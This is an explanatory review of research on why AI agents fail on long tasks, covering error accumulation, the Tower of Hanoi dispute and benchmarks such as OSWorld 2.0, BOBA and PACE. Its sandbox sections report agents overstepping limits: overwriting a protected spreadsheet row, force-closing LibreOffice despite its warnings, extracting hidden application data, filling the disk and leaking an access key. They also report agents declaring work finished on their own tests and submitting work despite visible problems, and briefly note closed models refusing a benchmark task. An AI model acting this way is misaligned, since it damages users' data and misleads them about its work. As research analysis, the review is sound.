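Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their results contradict its first assumption, because the accuracy of individual turns fell as the runs went on. This may be because the conversation gets longer or because it accumulates the model's own mistakes.

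To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any drop since the first turn must come from length. This drop was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, even in those large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because a model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

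Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results). Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, and the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so old mistakes were less likely to influence new answers. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn gave mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

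A model can also carry one mistake forward without making any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to state how many it had processed, add two numbers, copy out some text, and flag any code that had appeared before. Around step 100, Serval replaced the count in the model's last answer with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

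Serval also found that the parts of a step fail at different rates. Without interference, the count was right in all 8,000 steps, while the error rate for spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run but had no clear effect on the sums. A single value of *p* for the whole step would hide these differences. However, Serval's main results come from one small model, and the count only requires adding 1 each time, which is much easier than keeping the running sum.

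The assumption of independent errors also fails for models that reason. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. A formula with constant, independent errors fitted the results poorly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to its context build up together, and that the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold:

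accuracy = P(*E*₁² + … + *E*_q² < τ²)

Each *E* is a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, *q* is the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong, and τ is the threshold. Under this formula, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls, whereas *p*ᴴ falls from the first step. The formula fit most of the data well, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one.

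### How many steps can models execute?

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model can add up in a single turn, with reasoning allowed, before its accuracy falls below 80%. In 2025 GPT-5 managed 2,176, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432, Grok 4 with 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. Without reasoning, the large models they tested managed no more than six. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would make roughly one error in 9,750 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet roughly one in 1,900.

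These counts don't directly measure long chains of dependent steps, because the model receives all the words at once and can add them in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and again found that models needed to reason first to succeed at all.

Newer models also do worse as synthetic tasks get longer. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated research tasks from November, a strong model solved most short campaigns of experiments but only 8 of 14 with eight stages, while a scripted solver completed 13 of the 14. In 29 of 32 failures on still longer campaigns, the agent didn't fill the notebook it had for readings that would drop out of its context. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event causes the next. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score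 on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones, though the drop was smaller when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Both tests require much more than execution, so they can't show whether the 2025 limits on the running sum still hold.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers argued in 2025 over whether a model that fails when an easy task gets longer lacks the ability to reason or just makes a mistake along the way. The argument followed Apple's publication of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

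Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, got worse at around seven or eight disks, and then failed almost every time on larger ones. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

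In an early reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test. Some models had stopped partway through the list of moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, so every model automatically failed them.

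The objection to River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger instances in a revised version. Output limits are a much weaker explanation for the Hanoi results. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

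Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it managed 100 pairs of people when the boat held four, but had trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three, so the number of moves was a poor guide to that puzzle's difficulty.

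Sinha and colleagues offer a third explanation: the models know the plan, since they follow it correctly for many moves, and then make a mistake in carrying it out. The horizon formula shows how this could look like a collapse. Suppose a model gets every move right with a probability of 99%, however large the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
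| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

As the number of disks increases, success falls from likely to almost impossible over a range of four disks, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

But a constant error rate can't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. It's also unclear why models would reason less on harder puzzles if they were only making random errors. Raju and Netrapalli also attribute the decline to small errors that build up, but they don't assume the errors are independent.

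The dispute is partly about terms, since Shojaee and colleagues count following a known procedure as reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues call it execution. Under either name, the 2025 models couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves. The programs they wrote for Lawsen show that they could produce the method for the Tower of Hanoi. But that puzzle is a textbook exercise, so the programs are weak evidence that the models could plan a solution to an unfamiliar one.

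Checking each step can also let a system complete much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each move to a separate model call, repeated the call until one answer led by a set number of votes, and discarded suspicious responses. Without correction, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of success. A test that counts the first mistake as failure therefore measures the reliability of an uncorrected run, and a system built around the same model could do far better.

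### LongTransduction

LongTransduction, a test from September 2026, requires a model to keep its place in a long document, whereas the running sum requires it to carry one number forward. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) gives the example of an agent checking 20,000 invoice lines. If the final ledger is wrong, one overall score can't show whether the agent miscalculated a line, skipped one, or matched everything after a certain point to the wrong record.

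The test has four kinds of task: working out sums, sorting lists of identifiers, replacing codes with words from a dictionary, and rearranging tables. In the first, the model turns a line such as "[1]5+6" into "[1]5+6=11" and continues through the whole document. Each kind comes in four levels of difficulty, three formats and six lengths. For the first three kinds, the formats are lines numbered in order, lines numbered but shuffled, and unnumbered lines. The longest version has about 65,000 tokens of input and 61,000 of output.

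Seven open-weight models completed the full test, and their average accuracy per record fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, but its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. At the longest length, it got every record right in 41 of 240 documents. Qwen3.5 122B did so in 11, Qwen3.5 35B in two, and the other four models in none.

These errors aren't independent either. If each record had an independent 55.4% chance of being right, DeepSeek would complete a 20-record document about once in 135,000 attempts, and the real documents have hundreds or thousands of records. It completed 17% of the real documents because its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of task. At the longest length, it got 96% of the sums right but 26% of the table entries.

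Removing the line numbers cut average accuracy on the longest documents by 64% for sorting and 66% for dictionary lookups. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because the grader matches lines in an unnumbered document by position, and one skipped line can make all the later ones count as wrong. But on the sorting task, the models often wrote a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they were performing the right operation on the wrong line.

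The results cover only models that answer without reasoning, since the prompt says "Do not think." On the running sum, the same restriction limited large models to a few steps per turn. Willette and colleagues left out closed models, which in trial runs often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. They note that the test doesn't cover planning, choice of tools, interaction over several turns, or recovery from mistakes. An agent with a terminal could avoid the difficulty by writing a short script to do the sums.

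### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lies between these exercises and a full computer sandbox. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends if it can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the offer, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent can keep notes and set reminders. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

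The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The two Claude models are $245 apart, but the leaderboard gives each a margin of more than $1,000 either way, so five runs can't show which is better.

A bank balance is as easy to check as a running sum, but it reflects many more abilities. An agent could end the year with little money because it forgot an order or because it negotiated badly. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and also find good prices, so the score combines consistency with business skill. The horizon formula doesn't apply, because an agent can earn back money it lost earlier in the year.

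A similar test, *CEO-Bench* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that length is the main difficulty in such simulations. Its agents run a simulated company and try to end with as much cash as possible. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, a tenth of its usual length, every model tested still ended with less cash than it started with. Some investments may need more than 50 days to pay off, but agents that lose money that quickly have problems other than losing track of a long task.

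### Does the formula fit terminal tasks?

The deep terminal tasks that Huang and colleagues built seem at first to show that the formula holds for realistic work. Most have six segments, and a run stops at the first one it fails. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes a segment 88% of the time and completes all six in 47% of runs. GLM-5.3-Flash passes a segment 74% of the time and completes all six in 16% of runs. The formula predicts almost the same completion rates, 46% (0.88⁶) and 16% (0.74⁶).

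However, the agreement is largely arithmetic. To get the rate per segment, Huang and colleagues take the share of runs reaching each segment that pass it, and then calculate the geometric mean of these shares. For six segments, that means multiplying them together and taking the sixth root. But multiplying the shares already gives the proportion of runs that pass all six:

*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ × *c*₄ × *c*₅ × *c*₆ = share of runs that pass everything

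Raising the geometric mean to the sixth power undoes the root, so the result has to match the completion rate, apart from rounding and the tasks with fewer segments. This would be true even if pass rates differed widely between segments. A model that passed the six segments at rates of 0.60, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 would also have a geometric mean of 0.88 and complete about 46% of its runs.

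The rates therefore don't show that errors are independent or equally likely in every segment. Failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which suggests otherwise. All six models failed both attempts at 29 of the 90 tasks. If every task were equally hard and every run independent, this should have happened on fewer than one task.

A real test would measure the pass rate on single segments, use it to predict completion of whole tasks, and then compare the prediction with new runs.

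## What do sandbox benchmarks show that abstract tests leave out?

The running-sum test gives the model both the plan and the data, so it can't measure whether an agent can find information, choose a method, operate unfamiliar software, notice changes, ask for help or avoid doing damage. A model could keep a perfect total for thousands of steps and still be bad at all of these things.

### Failures that the running sum rules out

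When a task leaves the method open, an agent can choose a bad one. In the purchase-order task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, where messages change the budget rules partway through, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code instead of using the spreadsheet program, and it overwrote a protected row when it should have added the approved purchases below. Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the visible interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed one approval.

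Agents also stuck to early decisions about the order after later messages had contradicted them. In the visa task, where the financial certificate on file shows too little money, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking the user for a better certificate. When a model is tested on adding up numbers, it has no messages to watch and no user to ask.

Sandbox benchmarks show how an agent's performance varies with the software it operates, which a test of addition can't show because addition works the same way on every computer. *OS-Omni* (2026) tests agents on 300 tasks across desktop, phone and web. All three leading models it tested outperformed people on Linux, but the best results were 33.5 percentage points below people on iOS and 25.6 points below on macOS. The gap is even wider in *Running the Gauntlet*, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, where the best agent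 succeeded on 19.1% of tasks and people without special expertise succeeded on more than 80%.

Mistakes in a sandbox can also do damage. One agent in *OS-Omni* submitted the same bank transfer twice. Another made five confirmed travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own work. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Averaging accuracy over all 98 actions would give an excellent score despite the misdirected message, which mattered most to the user.

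### Completion falls on longer tasks

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones. These models were tested in June 2026. Newer agents complete more than 40% of the whole benchmark, so these rates are out of date, but agents may still complete a smaller share of longer tasks.

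Length may be only part of the cause, as with the drop from the original OSWorld, because longer tasks may also involve more applications and checkpoints.

Short tasks can be hard for agents too. *OSWORLD 2.0* calls a task easy for people if it takes them less than half an hour, and easy for agents if five models average a partial score above 0.7. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average below 0.3. These percentages fit a group of only nine tasks, with one easy for agents and four hard. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, or watch an edited video to see whether it looks right. An agent that sees only occasional screenshots has trouble with both.

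### Ten kinds of difficulty

The makers of OSWorld 2.0 tagged each task with the difficulties it contains. Most of these have no equivalent in the running sum.

| Difficulty | Tasks (of 108) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining sources | 46 | Match receipts to bank charges |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | Rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing |
| Inferring unstated information | 43 | Find the employee's details in an old expense report |
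| Tracking many items | 43 | Keep a long list of purchase requests up to date |
| Resolving conflicts | 39 | Decide whether an old rule or a later correction applies |
| Editing media | 30 | Edit a video, image or sound file |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | Take account codes from the reimbursement guideline |
| Changing circumstances | 10 | Revise the claim after a new email |
| Moving screen elements | 6 | Close a drifting advertisement |
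| Asking the user | 6 | Request a missing document |

Since an average score by tag can't show what caused the failures, *OSWORLD 2.0* also labels individual runs of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. A run is Handled if the agent reached the tagged difficulty and dealt with it, Blocked if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and Untested if the agent never reached it, worked around it, or failed for an unrelated reason.

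An agent's success rate on tasks tagged as having moving advertisements can understate how well it handles moving targets. Suppose an agent attempts ten such tasks. It fails to log in to the booking site in six, keeps missing the advertisement's close button in two, and closes the advertisement and finishes the booking in the other two. Its success rate is 20%, but it closed the advertisement in two of the four runs where it met one. The rate can also overstate this ability if an agent gets credit by changing the page's code instead of clicking a moving button.

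The lowest scores are on tasks that involve inference, many items, conflicts or changing circumstances, and the paper concludes from this that all the agents are weak at finding and keeping track of hidden information. That conclusion relies partly on average scores by tag, so the same caution applies. It also fits some models less well than others. Opus 4.7's partial score was about 45% on tasks with changing circumstances, slightly above its 43.9% for visual precision and 44.0% for media editing.

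Some of the comparisons between models are weaker still. Opus 4.7 scored 52.0% on the six tasks that require asking the user, while GPT-5.5 scored 43.1%, and the paper treats this as a sign that Opus has better judgement about when to ask. With so few tasks, the nine-point difference equals about half the credit for a single task, so one lucky run could account for it.

### How much effort goes into repairs?

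To see how agents spend their time, the researchers divided runs into five-step windows and labelled the activity in each. Agents spent 15.5% of the windows working out what was on the screen and 9.8% checking results. Every model spent less than 7% on error recovery and repairs to earlier work combined. Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair.

*OSWORLD 2.0* takes this as evidence that agents would finish many more tasks if they monitored and corrected themselves more. That may be right, but the percentage alone can't show it, because an agent that makes few mistakes would also spend little time on repairs, and one that notices a wrong account code can fix it in a single step. The individual runs make the claim more persuasive, because in them agents noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWORLD 2.0*, its co-lead Mengqi Yuan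 said that agents are often reluctant to go back over earlier steps even when something looks wrong.

### Side effects and shortcuts

The benchmark's side-effect checks found problems besides the leaked access key. In one audio-mixing task, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and ended up filling the disk. Another kind of check, which Yuan described in the talk, uses lookalike websites to test whether an agent clicks through to an unsafe site without noticing.

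Agents also forced their way past obstacles. One repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Someone who wants fifty files renamed probably doesn't care whether the agent uses a script or clicks on each one, but shutting down a program that may hold unsaved work is much worse. The 33% figure doesn't distinguish harmless shortcuts from reckless ones.

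### The same work alone and inside a project

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) comes closer to separating length from the other difficulties by testing the same subtasks alone and as parts of a long project. The benchmark has 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds, in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their own records. Agents can also write and run code. Later stages depend on decisions, calculations and files from earlier ones, and a project can take thousands of steps. Grading combines checks on the final state with written marking criteria, averaging 195 criteria per project.

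The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project. That result may make the agents look worse than they are, since even an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 195 criteria would complete only about 14% of projects (0.99¹⁹⁵). But the agents also left most of the subtasks unfinished, so they were missing more than a few final details.

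Chua graded a subset of the subtasks by identical criteria, both on their own and inside complete projects. Agents did substantially worse inside complete projects. This is better evidence about the effect of task length than the OSWorld 2.0 results by duration, because the subtasks and grading criteria stay the same.

Two explanations remain for failures late in a project: the agent has a long history to keep track of, and it may be building on its own earlier mistakes. A better memory would help with the history, but an agent with a perfect memory could still base a budget on a wrong total. In *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects, agents reuse their own earlier files, and new feedback can require them to revise both an old result and everything based on it.

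*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar comparison in programming. Ten coding agents worked on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 open-source projects. On average, they completed 95% of the requests when each was given on its own, but only 51% when each request built on the last.

The trouble came from mistakes that the agents missed, not from messy code. Agent-written code that had passed an outside check was nearly as good a starting point as human code. But agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and the next request failed about twice as often if it built on broken code. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

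When the agent learned from an outside check that its work was wrong and had one chance to repair it, completion rose from 51% to 59%. Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests. So undetected mistakes cause some of the later failures, but one round of repairs recovered only 8 of the 44 points lost. Doubling the 5% failure rate from the separate requests would give only 10%, so a doubling can't explain the whole drop by itself.

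OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, reports another large gap on EvoClaw, a benchmark of successive tasks in the same codebase. Agents often score above 80% on isolated coding tasks, while the best system in EvoClaw's first release scored 38.03%. But the 80% figure seems to describe isolated tasks in general, so some of the gap could come from differences in tasks and scoring.

### Can a log show why an agent failed?

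A sandbox reveals more kinds of failure than the running-sum test, but several can occur in the same run, and someone then has to read hundreds of steps to decide which failures mattered.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to study this more systematically. They lengthened tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots), either by inserting necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining separate tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, success fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

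This design isolates the effect of length much better than comparing unrelated short and long tasks does. The running sum still isolates it better, because an extra permission check adds a new kind of possible error as well as length.

Wang and colleagues had a model judge read the logs of failed runs and assign the failures to seven categories. It attributed 72.5% to problems that arise as the agent works, such as bad plans and accumulated mistakes, and 27.5% to limits in the agent's design, such as poor memory. These percentages are uncertain because two human experts who labelled 40 failed runs reached a kappa of only 0.61. The judge reached 0.84 with one human annotator on 40 runs, but this shows only that it read the logs much as that person did, and that person's reading may not be correct.

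*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Even a careful reader of the log could then blame the run's length for its bad outcome, although the agent's difficulties were what made the run long.

Researchers can settle such questions by changing one thing and running the agent again. This is easy in the running sum, where they can plant a wrong total at any turn. It's harder in a realistic project, but Chen (2026) did it in *Take It From Here*. Agents took over existing software projects and had to work out from a long history of requests which requirements still applied, then make a new change. Across 37 takeovers and six combinations of model and harness, they fully delivered the change in 11 of 222 runs (4.95%). When Chen gave them the correct requirements, they did so in 18 of 222 (8.11%).

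Misunderstood requirements were therefore a fairly small part of the problem. Even when given the correct list of requirements, the agents passed the tests for the new change only 9.01% of the time, although they rarely broke the existing software. Someone reading the logs could easily have thought misunderstandings were a large part of the problem, because none of the six combinations had got the requirements fully right.

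Experiments like this weaken the case for relying on abstract tests to find causes, but don't remove it. Chen's correction replaced a whole set of requirements at once, while a running-sum experiment can change a single number and repeat the test thousands of times. However, an effect found in the running sum, such as self-conditioning, may not matter in real work.

### Does self-conditioning happen in realistic tasks?

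In the running-sum task, models that answered without reasoning made more new mistakes when their context already contained old ones. To test for the same effect in agents, a researcher could prepare two copies of a computer in the same correct state. One agent would get a history of work without mistakes, and the other a history with mistakes that had since been fixed. If the second agent then did worse, the record of those mistakes would be the cause.

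To look for self-conditioning in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read another group's annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks and picked out the runs in which an agent seemed to repeat or build on its earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) were "similar to self-conditioning".

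This evidence is suggestive at best. In one WebShop example, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. It may have been imitating its earlier failures, or it may have had no better idea. The analysis also covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents made similar mistakes and recovered. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective, and give this as a reason for using a controlled test. But elsewhere in the paper they say the appendix demonstrates that self-conditioning is a significant failure mode in realistic benchmarks, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

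Wang and colleagues have a category called history error accumulation, which is mostly different from self-conditioning. In one of their examples, an agent builds a database table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so every result is inflated, even if the agent carries out the later steps perfectly. With self-conditioning, the agent would become more likely to make new mistakes, including in work that didn't use the faulty table.

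When Gupta repaired the code, the earlier mistake stopped harming later requests. If the agents could still see that mistake in their history, this suggests that the harm came from the broken code rather than from seeing the mistake. Reasoning also removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models on the running-sum task, and most agents on OSWorld 2.0 ran with reasoning on. Self-conditioning could still affect some agents in long projects, but nobody has isolated it there. For now, the better-supported explanation is that agents build on mistakes they haven't noticed.

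## Can cheap tests predict scores on agent benchmarks?

A cheap test can predict agent scores without measuring anything an agent does. The running sum is useful only if it measures an ability that long tasks need, as it is supposed to. A statistical proxy only requires that models that do well on its questions also tend to do well on the agent benchmark. In a primary school, for example, height predicts reading scores because taller children are usually older. But the prediction fails within a single class, where the children are all about the same age.

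### How PACE builds a proxy

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) built statistical proxies for four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GAIA, SWE-bench Multimodal and SWT-bench. SWE-bench Multimodal, like SWE-bench Verified, asks agents to fix bugs, but its bug reports include screenshots or diagrams. In SWT-bench, agents write tests that fail before a bug is fixed and pass afterwards.

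The method has four steps:

1. Fourteen models answer questions from 19 cheap benchmarks, on subjects such as science, maths, coding, planning and images. This gives a table with 14 rows and 44,238 columns, one for each question. The models' agent scores come from a leaderboard called the OpenHands Index, which runs every model in the same harness.
2. PACE sets one model aside and uses the other 13 to choose 100 questions. It picks some of them only because the models' results on the question rise or fall with their agent scores. For the rest, it also considers how much the question contributes to the main patterns in the whole table.
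3. It fits a regression, which gives each question a weight. The predicted agent score is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀, where *x* is the model's result on a question and *w* is the question's weight.
4. It predicts the agent score of the model it set aside, then repeats the process for each of the other models.

In the second step, PACE ignores whether the relation is positive or negative, so a question that the better agents tend to get wrong is as useful as one they tend to get right. The questions therefore don't have to measure an agent's skill.

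With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Suppose six of the 13 models get a question right at random. The chance that they are exactly the six best agents is 1 in 1,716, so it would happen with about 26 of 44,238 such questions. The fourth step guards against this, because a question that matched by luck shouldn't help predict the score of a model that PACE hasn't used.

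These are the results for the models left out:

| Target | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

Getting equally good estimates by running a random part of the agent benchmark costs about 100 times as much as using the proxy. The proxy's saving applies to each new model but excludes the cost of setup, which required all 14 models to answer the whole pool of questions and run the agent benchmarks.

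### Are the small errors impressive?

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table and also the worst rank correlation. This can happen when models have similar scores. If every model scored between 70% and 78%, guessing 74% each time would never be more than four points off, but it wouldn't show which model was best. When OpenHands launched its index, it found only a small gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals on SWE-bench Verified.

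Song and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, which always predicts the average score of the other models. The closest comparison in the paper is with Lasso, a standard regression method that chooses its own questions. On SWE-bench Verified, Lasso could barely rank the models (its rank correlation was 0.15), yet its average error was just 2.82 points. PACE's error of 2.09 points is only about 0.7 lower, so it is weak evidence that the proxy works on this benchmark.

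The cheap questions do contain information about agent scores, and the evidence for this is better across all four targets. At its strictest setting, Lasso averaged a rank correlation of zero and an error of 7.49 points, about twice PACE's 3.80.

It is hard to tell from 14 models how well the cheap tests predict agent scores. The paper gives no error bars, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The result also depends on how PACE handles the noise in scores from a few hundred tasks. It resamples the tasks to produce many slightly different versions of each model's score, and fits the weights to all of them. Without this step, the correlation on SWE-bench Verified drops to 0.39.

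Eleven of the 14 models also share a developer with at least one other in the pool, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex. When PACE leaves out Opus 4.6, it can still learn from Opus 4.5. Leaving out all of a company's models at once would be a harder test, as *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does when predicting scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from scores on software tasks.

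None of the four targets was built around hour-long work on a whole computer. The fifth part of the OpenHands Index, in which agents build applications from scratch over a long run, comes closer, but PACE doesn't include it. This part also separates the models more clearly. In *The OpenHands Index*, an update to the index, Michelini and Neubig describe bug fixing as a competitive field with many good results, but say the Claude and GPT models are well ahead at building applications. A proxy for OSWorld 2.0 would first need full runs from a dozen or more models, which would be expensive.

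### Visual puzzles and a text benchmark

*PACE* also claims that the chosen questions show which skills each agent benchmark demands. There is good reason to doubt this, because SWE-bench Verified tasks consist of text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen for it involve images. Most of these come from VisualPuzzles, a set of picture puzzles, and VisualWebBench, which tests whether a model understands web pages. Only 25 of the questions chosen for SWE-bench Multimodal involve images, even though its bug reports contain pictures.

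Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separate the leading models most sharply, while most of the models can already answer the simpler coding questions. That is a good reason to use visual questions for prediction, but the selection then depends on which questions happen to divide these 14 models. For example, if some of the models couldn't read images, a visual question might mostly separate those models from the rest.

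The number of questions hardly matters either. With only 25 questions, the average error is 4.02 points and the rank correlation is 0.83, about as good as with 100. We would expect this if the proxy mostly measures a model's general ability, since a fairly small test can measure that.

### Why APTBench found almost no relation

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *APTBench*. They compared models' scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and coding with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative. Six models scored between 86% and 88% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

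Both findings can be true, partly because PACE picks its questions, while Qin and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores. Many questions in a general test are either so easy that every strong model gets them right or unrelated to agent scores. These questions count towards the average, but PACE can leave them out.

The two studies also tested different versions of the models. Qin and colleagues wanted to help developers judge a model early in its training, before it can follow complex instructions, so they gave the general tests to early versions, called base models. But they took the agent scores from the finished versions, and a company can greatly improve a model's agent skills between those versions. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on school maths problems, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92%, yet the finished models did about equally well on SWE-bench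 Verified. PACE used the same version of each model for both kinds of test.

The range of scores matters too. On two of the general tests, most models scored between 80% and 90%, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20% to over 60%. When models differ little on a test, noise can hide any relation with another test. If *S* is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and *N* is the standard deviation of the noise, the highest correlation to expect is:

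*r* = √(*S*² / (*S*² + *N*²))

If the noise is two points, the correlation can reach at most 0.95 when the true spread is six points, and at most 0.45 when it is one point. The noise can easily be this large, because Qin and colleagues took the scores from developers' own reports. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that using a different harness can change a score by more than five points.

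Zeng and Papailiopoulos also studied a much wider pool of 84 models, from ones with a billion parameters to GPT-5.5, using 2,604 published scores on 133 benchmarks. Models with high scores on SWE-bench Verified also tended to have high scores on AIME and MATH-500, two sets of maths problems. Almost any two tests will be related when some models are much stronger than others at everything.

In small tables without missing scores, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. The first is roughly the model's general ability, and the second reflects which subjects it is better at. However, the table with the most benchmarks covers 13 benchmarks but only six models, and it takes few numbers to describe the differences between so few models.

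Qin and colleagues did find questions that predict agent scores from base models' answers. They turned successful agent runs into multiple-choice and completion questions. In one type, the model sees the first steps of a bug fix and must give the next one, such as rerunning the script that reproduces the bug. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The change from base to finished models therefore can't be the only reason that the general tests failed.

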